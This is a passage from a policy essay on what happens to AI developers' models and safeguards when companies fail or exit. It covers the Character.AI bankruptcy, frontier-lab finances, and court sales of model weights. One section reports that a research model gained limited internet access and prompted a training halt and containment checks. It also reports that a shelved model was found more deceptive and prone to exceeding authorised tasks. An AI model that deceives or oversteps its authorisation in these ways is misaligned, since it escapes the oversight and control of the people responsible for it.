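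Nuclear accident insurance is a partial model. In 1957, when commercial reactors had almost no accident record, US insurers pooled their money to cover them and Congress limited the operators' total liability. After Three Mile Island, the insurers paid roughly $70 million in claims and legal costs. Since 1975, every reactor owner has also had to contribute if a serious accident uses up the private insurance. A similar arrangement could survive the exit of one AI developer, because the others would still owe their share. It would be weaker than the nuclear version if it had only five or six members, especially if the same fall in investment hit all of them.

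Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government insure the largest risks and charge each developer a fee based on how dangerous that developer is. The government would have to rely on expert judgment to set the fee, and companies would lobby to lower it. Limiting liability without such a fee would recreate the judgment-proof problem, because it would protect rich companies from losses they could have paid for.

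All these proposals are better at making developers careful before release than at getting repairs to people afterwards. The punitive damages Weil proposes could lead a company to spend more on testing, but they would not provide anyone to maintain a system after its developer is gone. Only tail cover, bonds and protected funds would make money available for that maintenance.

### Character.AI with a safety fund and a resolution plan

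The News International reported that Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy. The company blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. No regulator could reasonably have required it to pay for six months of such losses in advance, because that would have taken about $50 million, more than the combined cash from the two winning bids.

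Keeping only the safeguards running would have been much cheaper. Suppose that when the company barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, a state had required it to put a year's pay for 15 safety staff into a trust. At $300,000 a person, an invented but plausible figure, that comes to $4.5 million, or about 16 days of the company's losses. Creditors could not have claimed the money. The people who ran the age checks and monitoring could have stayed through the sale, with bonuses for turning down other offers, and shown the buyer's staff how those systems worked.

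Making the buyer keep the safeguards would have been a job for the resolution plan, since the fund could not have done it. The plan would have listed the measures any owner had to continue, specified who would hold the users' risk scores, and provided for deleting or securing minors' chats. Regulators could have argued about these terms for months while the company still had money.

In October, a few weeks before the general deadline for objecting to the sale, the states gave notice of "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". This was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* gave the deadline as 18 November. The company had signed the platform contract on 16 November, and the US Trustee appointed the privacy ombudsman on the day of the deadline.

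A plan would also have clarified the status of the safeguards. When the company announced the ban, it described its measures as in many respects "more conservative than our peers" (quoted by Giella). A new owner could relax them and say it was only following normal industry practice. That excuse would be harder to make if the company had agreed with regulators that the ban was a condition of running the service.

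Bidders would have known about the conditions from the start and would probably have offered less. If the winner had deducted the cost of a second year of safety staff from its $24.7 million in cash, the creditors would have lost almost a fifth of that sum. The creditors may include families, so protecting future users could have reduced the compensation for people already harmed.

The plan would also have needed the backing of a law, because Judge Shannon could have approved a sale that ignored a voluntary plan, much as a bankruptcy court can depart from a bank's plan. California's rule on users who express suicidal thoughts covers every operator. A law on age checks with the same coverage would have bound Smirks and Pangs, and the trust would have given the buyer a staff able to comply with it.

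## What financial trouble at a frontier lab would mean

Character.AI was a small company that ran its chatbots largely on other companies' models. A frontier lab, which trains the most capable models itself, would leave much more behind. Many businesses build products on its hosted models, and it may own models it has judged unsafe to release. OpenAI and its rivals also spend at a rate that only continued growth can support.

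### How secure the labs are

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. But the adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some costs, was $10.9 billion. The Financial Times put the quarterly loss at $13.5 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

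OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was about $38.5 billion, according to Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Spending exceeded revenue by only about $21 billion, so nearly half of the loss must have come from something other than running the business. Cash burn is a better guide than net loss to how long a company can last. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, well above earlier forecasts, and another $40 billion in 2027.

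Investors cover the gap. By November, OpenAI had completed the first $11 billion of a funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off listing its shares until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At the 2026 rate, $11 billion would cover the gap for about three months. OpenAI has other cash, so it is not about to run out, but it will have to keep persuading investors to fund it for years.

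Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a July presentation with projections that OpenAI will spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, with $278 billion more cash going out than coming in. Revenue would have to grow from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year. OpenAI is growing faster than that now, but few companies of that size have kept up such a pace.

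Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. It had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). In the third quarter of 2026 it lost $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, although Dina notes that the two companies count sales through partners differently. In November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history, according to CBS News (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

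Anthropic's weakness is that it has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to cloud companies, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases. It owes much of this even if its customers use little. Those customers mostly pay by usage, and many can leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, roughly 2% of its cloud commitments. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it might have to lower its prices, and OpenAI has been cutting its own aggressively.

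xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows what can happen to a lab that spends like the leading labs but sells far less. Bloomberg reported that xAI lost $1.46 billion in the third quarter of 2025 on revenue of $107 million. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026, and the combined company now also earns money by renting computing power to Anthropic.

Bankruptcy at OpenAI or Anthropic in the next year therefore looks unlikely. Over five years it is harder to dismiss, particularly since a loss of confidence among investors would probably hit both. In the earlier model, a lab with a mean of ten years to exit leaves before fixing an ordinary fault, which takes a month on average, less than 1% of the time. For a rare fault that takes two years to find and fix, it leaves first one time in six.

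### Sora, dropped by a company that could afford it

A financially healthy lab can still abandon a product. In March 2026, less than a month after announcing $110 billion in new investment, OpenAI said it was closing Sora, its app for making short videos with AI. The app was about six months old, and Disney had agreed in December to let users generate Disney characters. OpenAI wanted the computing power for other work. It said Sora's researchers would keep studying how to simulate the physical world, which could help robots.

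OpenAI was changing its business, as Ford was when it decided to leave Argo. OpenAI kept the researchers and presumably the records. Nobody could use the app to make new videos once the servers stopped.

The videos people had already made still circulated, however. OpenAI had put visible watermarks on them, but people learned to remove these. It had also kept search tools that could trace a video back to Sora, which someone harmed by a fake video in 2028 may still need. OpenAI could keep those tools running at little cost, but outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

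Most users are more likely to face this kind of exit than a lab's insolvency. It is also less dangerous, because there is still a solvent company that people can sue, question or ask for help.

### What it cost OpenAI to stop

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. Then a research model gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

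OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

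OpenAI has not published what any of this cost. At its average rate for the quarter, it would have lost about $1.3 billion over the 11 days of the second pause. It would have lost most of that even without the pause, but it got less progress for the money. Anthropic's accounts allow another rough estimate: Kahn reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, or about $54 million a day. If a lab of that size stopped all its research for 11 days and found no other use for the machines, it would waste roughly $590 million, more than ten times Character.AI's combined cash from its auction.

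Whether a lab short of cash would have done the same can only be inferred, because no frontier lab is known to have faced the choice in that position. A pause saves little money if the lab must pay for its computers whether it uses them or not. It also uses up time before the next funding deadline and delays the model that might impress investors. Madsen's study of airlines found more accidents at companies just short of their profit targets, which suggests that the temptation to skip a pause would be greatest at a lab that needed one more successful launch.

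Money may not decide the matter. OpenAI was losing more than $100 million a day when it stopped, and it was probably already seeking investors for the new round. Research is a lab's largest computing cost, so a lab in real difficulty might also train less, which would mean fewer dangerous new models. Anthropic spent four times as much on computing for research as on serving its customers.

A lab short of cash would probably still pause briefly in an emergency, because an escaped model could destroy the company. It is less certain that the lab would shelve a finished model. The lab sets the standard the model has to meet, and managers who need the revenue could lower it slightly without anyone outside noticing.

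### Merger, mass hiring and rescue

If a large lab ran out of money, another company would probably buy it before it reached bankruptcy court. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have the money, and they already supply the labs with computing power. Competition authorities might object, but US merger policy makes some allowance for a company that would otherwise fail. A merger is the safest unplanned exit because the servers, staff and legal duties can all stay together, though the new owner decides how much to spend on them.

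A licence-and-hire deal could happen much faster. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs and already had rights to use OpenAI's technology. The board reinstated Altman and most people stayed. If they had left, OpenAI would have kept ChatGPT and its legal responsibilities but lost nearly everyone able to fix the product. OpenAI had plenty of money at the time, so a large cash reserve would not have stopped them from leaving.

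The government might also step in. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make its data centres cheaper to finance, and then withdrew the remark. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, answered that there would be no federal bailout because other American companies would take a failed lab's place. His argument is close to Wildavsky's view that parts of a system should be free to fail. Other labs could continue the industry's progress, but they can't easily repair a model they did not build. The government could change its mind if several labs failed together, or if it feared losing control of a model with military uses.

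### Weights, licences and data in a court sale

The remaining possibility is a sale through Chapter 11, on which courts have given little guidance. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (June 2026), published before Character.AI filed, found virtually no earlier cases to learn from. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, analyses companies that adapt or rent somebody else's model and deliberately leaves out those that, like frontier labs, both develop and provide their own.

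When a company files for bankruptcy, its property becomes an "estate" that goes towards paying its creditors. The estate includes almost everything the company owns, but it gains no rights that the company lacked. An AI model can be harder to sell than a factory or a patent because it is a bundle of trained weights, data, software and contracts, and the lab may own some parts and only rent others.

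A lab controls its weights more clearly than its other assets. Copyright may not protect them, because an automatic process produces them. Trade-secret law probably does, but only while they stay secret. Creditors therefore have a reason to guard the weights, since a leaked model would be worth far less to a buyer. The bankruptcy estate could still sell several licences to the same model, so more companies could end up with copies.

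Licences are harder to transfer. A bankrupt company can normally pass its contracts to a buyer even if the contracts forbid it, but courts often require the owner's consent to transfer a non-exclusive licence to patents or copyrighted material. Some courts also prevent the bankrupt company from keeping such a licence without consent, even if it has no plan to sell. Morgan Lewis lists the federal circuits covering Delaware and California among them, and a large AI company would be most likely to file in one of those states. A buyer could therefore acquire the weights without the right to use some of the software or data that the lab used with them.

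A publisher might end a lab's licence to its articles when the lab goes bankrupt. According to Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* (2026), courts have not decided whether anyone may then still use a model already trained on those articles. The weights might count as a new asset, or they might depend on the old licence. A free-and-clear sale would not settle this, because its protection does not cover the buyer's own use of the model.

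Spencer Fane also points to assets that a bankruptcy adviser might overlook, such as years of internal messages, engineering records and human judgments of a model's answers. Other AI developers will pay for these because they make good training material. They also contain much of what a lab has learned from its mistakes, so those lessons have a market value that Starsky's list of failures never had. But a buyer who wants the text for training has no need to study what went wrong, and lawyers would have to remove confidential legal advice before the sale. Internal investigations of serious incidents often count as such advice, so the most useful records might be removed.

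### A restricted model and a duty to creditors

The managers of a company in Chapter 11 usually keep running it, but they have a duty to get as much value as they can for the estate. Suppose a lab lets only a few vetted customers use one of its models because it is good at breaking into computer networks. One bidder offers $8 billion for everything and will accept no limits on how it uses the models. Another offers $6 billion and promises to keep the restrictions. Choosing the second would cost the creditors $2 billion.

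In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. It is unclear how much of this rule would still apply if OpenAI became insolvent and went through a court sale, because creditors are not shareholders and a buyer would not have made the agreement.

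The judge would have some room to protect the public. Courts can approve the "highest or otherwise best" offer, which need not be the largest. In *Midlantic* (1986), the US Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon a site full of contaminated oil in breach of state safety laws. Export controls and national-security reviews could also block a foreign buyer. These protections are strongest where a law already covers the hazard. A lab's voluntary restriction lacks that legal backing, and a judge would have days or weeks to decide whether to keep it if doing so meant $2 billion less for creditors.

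### Buyers, off switches and copies

The optimistic case is strong for hosted models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's computing costs for serving customers were $2.4 billion, or about $13 million a day, while its revenue averaged $90 million a day. Even with other costs, such as staff, a bankrupt lab with figures like these could stop its research and still run a profitable service, which someone would want to buy. If nobody bought it, the lab could switch the models off.

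A service without research would not stay profitable for long, though. Customers who can leave without notice would move to better models, and some would leave as soon as they heard about the bankruptcy. Being able to leave protects customers, but their departures could turn a cash shortage into a collapse.

Other customers could not move so quickly. A hospital or bank that has tested one model for a particular job would have to test its replacement, and might have to choose between stopping the work and using an untested model. Shutting down the service could therefore cause a lot of harm, which would put pressure on a court to keep it running even with too few people to monitor it.

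The off switch also works only while nobody else has the weights. A frontier model is a set of files that a thief could copy onto a modest number of disks. Protecting it requires security staff, who might leave if their shares became worthless. Kahn notes that Anthropic's models run in its cloud suppliers' data centres, and in a bankruptcy those suppliers would be among its largest creditors. They have strong reasons to protect the files, including their own reputations. But if one copy reached the internet, the model would in effect become open-weight.

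### Promises made in advance

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A voluntary exit like this could go even better than Uber's sale to Aurora, because a solvent lab would hand over its staff and knowledge on purpose.

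OpenAI decides for itself whether another project qualifies for its charter's promise to stop competing and help, and the charter left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic on price in the autumn of 2026, after Anthropic had overtaken it in quarterly revenue. The promise applies if a rival succeeds, not if OpenAI itself fails, and a lab that had run out of money could offer little help.

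No leading lab is known to have published a plan for its own insolvency. In November 2025, Anthropic made a related promise to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", so that old models remain available for study and possible later use. The promise does not cover what should happen to the weights when the company ends, at which point a court would have to decide who gets them.

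A lab could not safely wait until it was in financial trouble to decide what should happen to a dangerous model. If it deleted a dangerous but valuable model shortly before filing for bankruptcy, creditors could accuse its directors of destroying the estate's property. A contract that handed the weights to a government or another lab in the event of bankruptcy might also fail, because US law limits terms that take effect on insolvency, as Spencer Fane notes. The arrangement would have to take effect earlier, for example when the lab's cash fell below a year's spending, or rest on a law that applied to every owner of the model.
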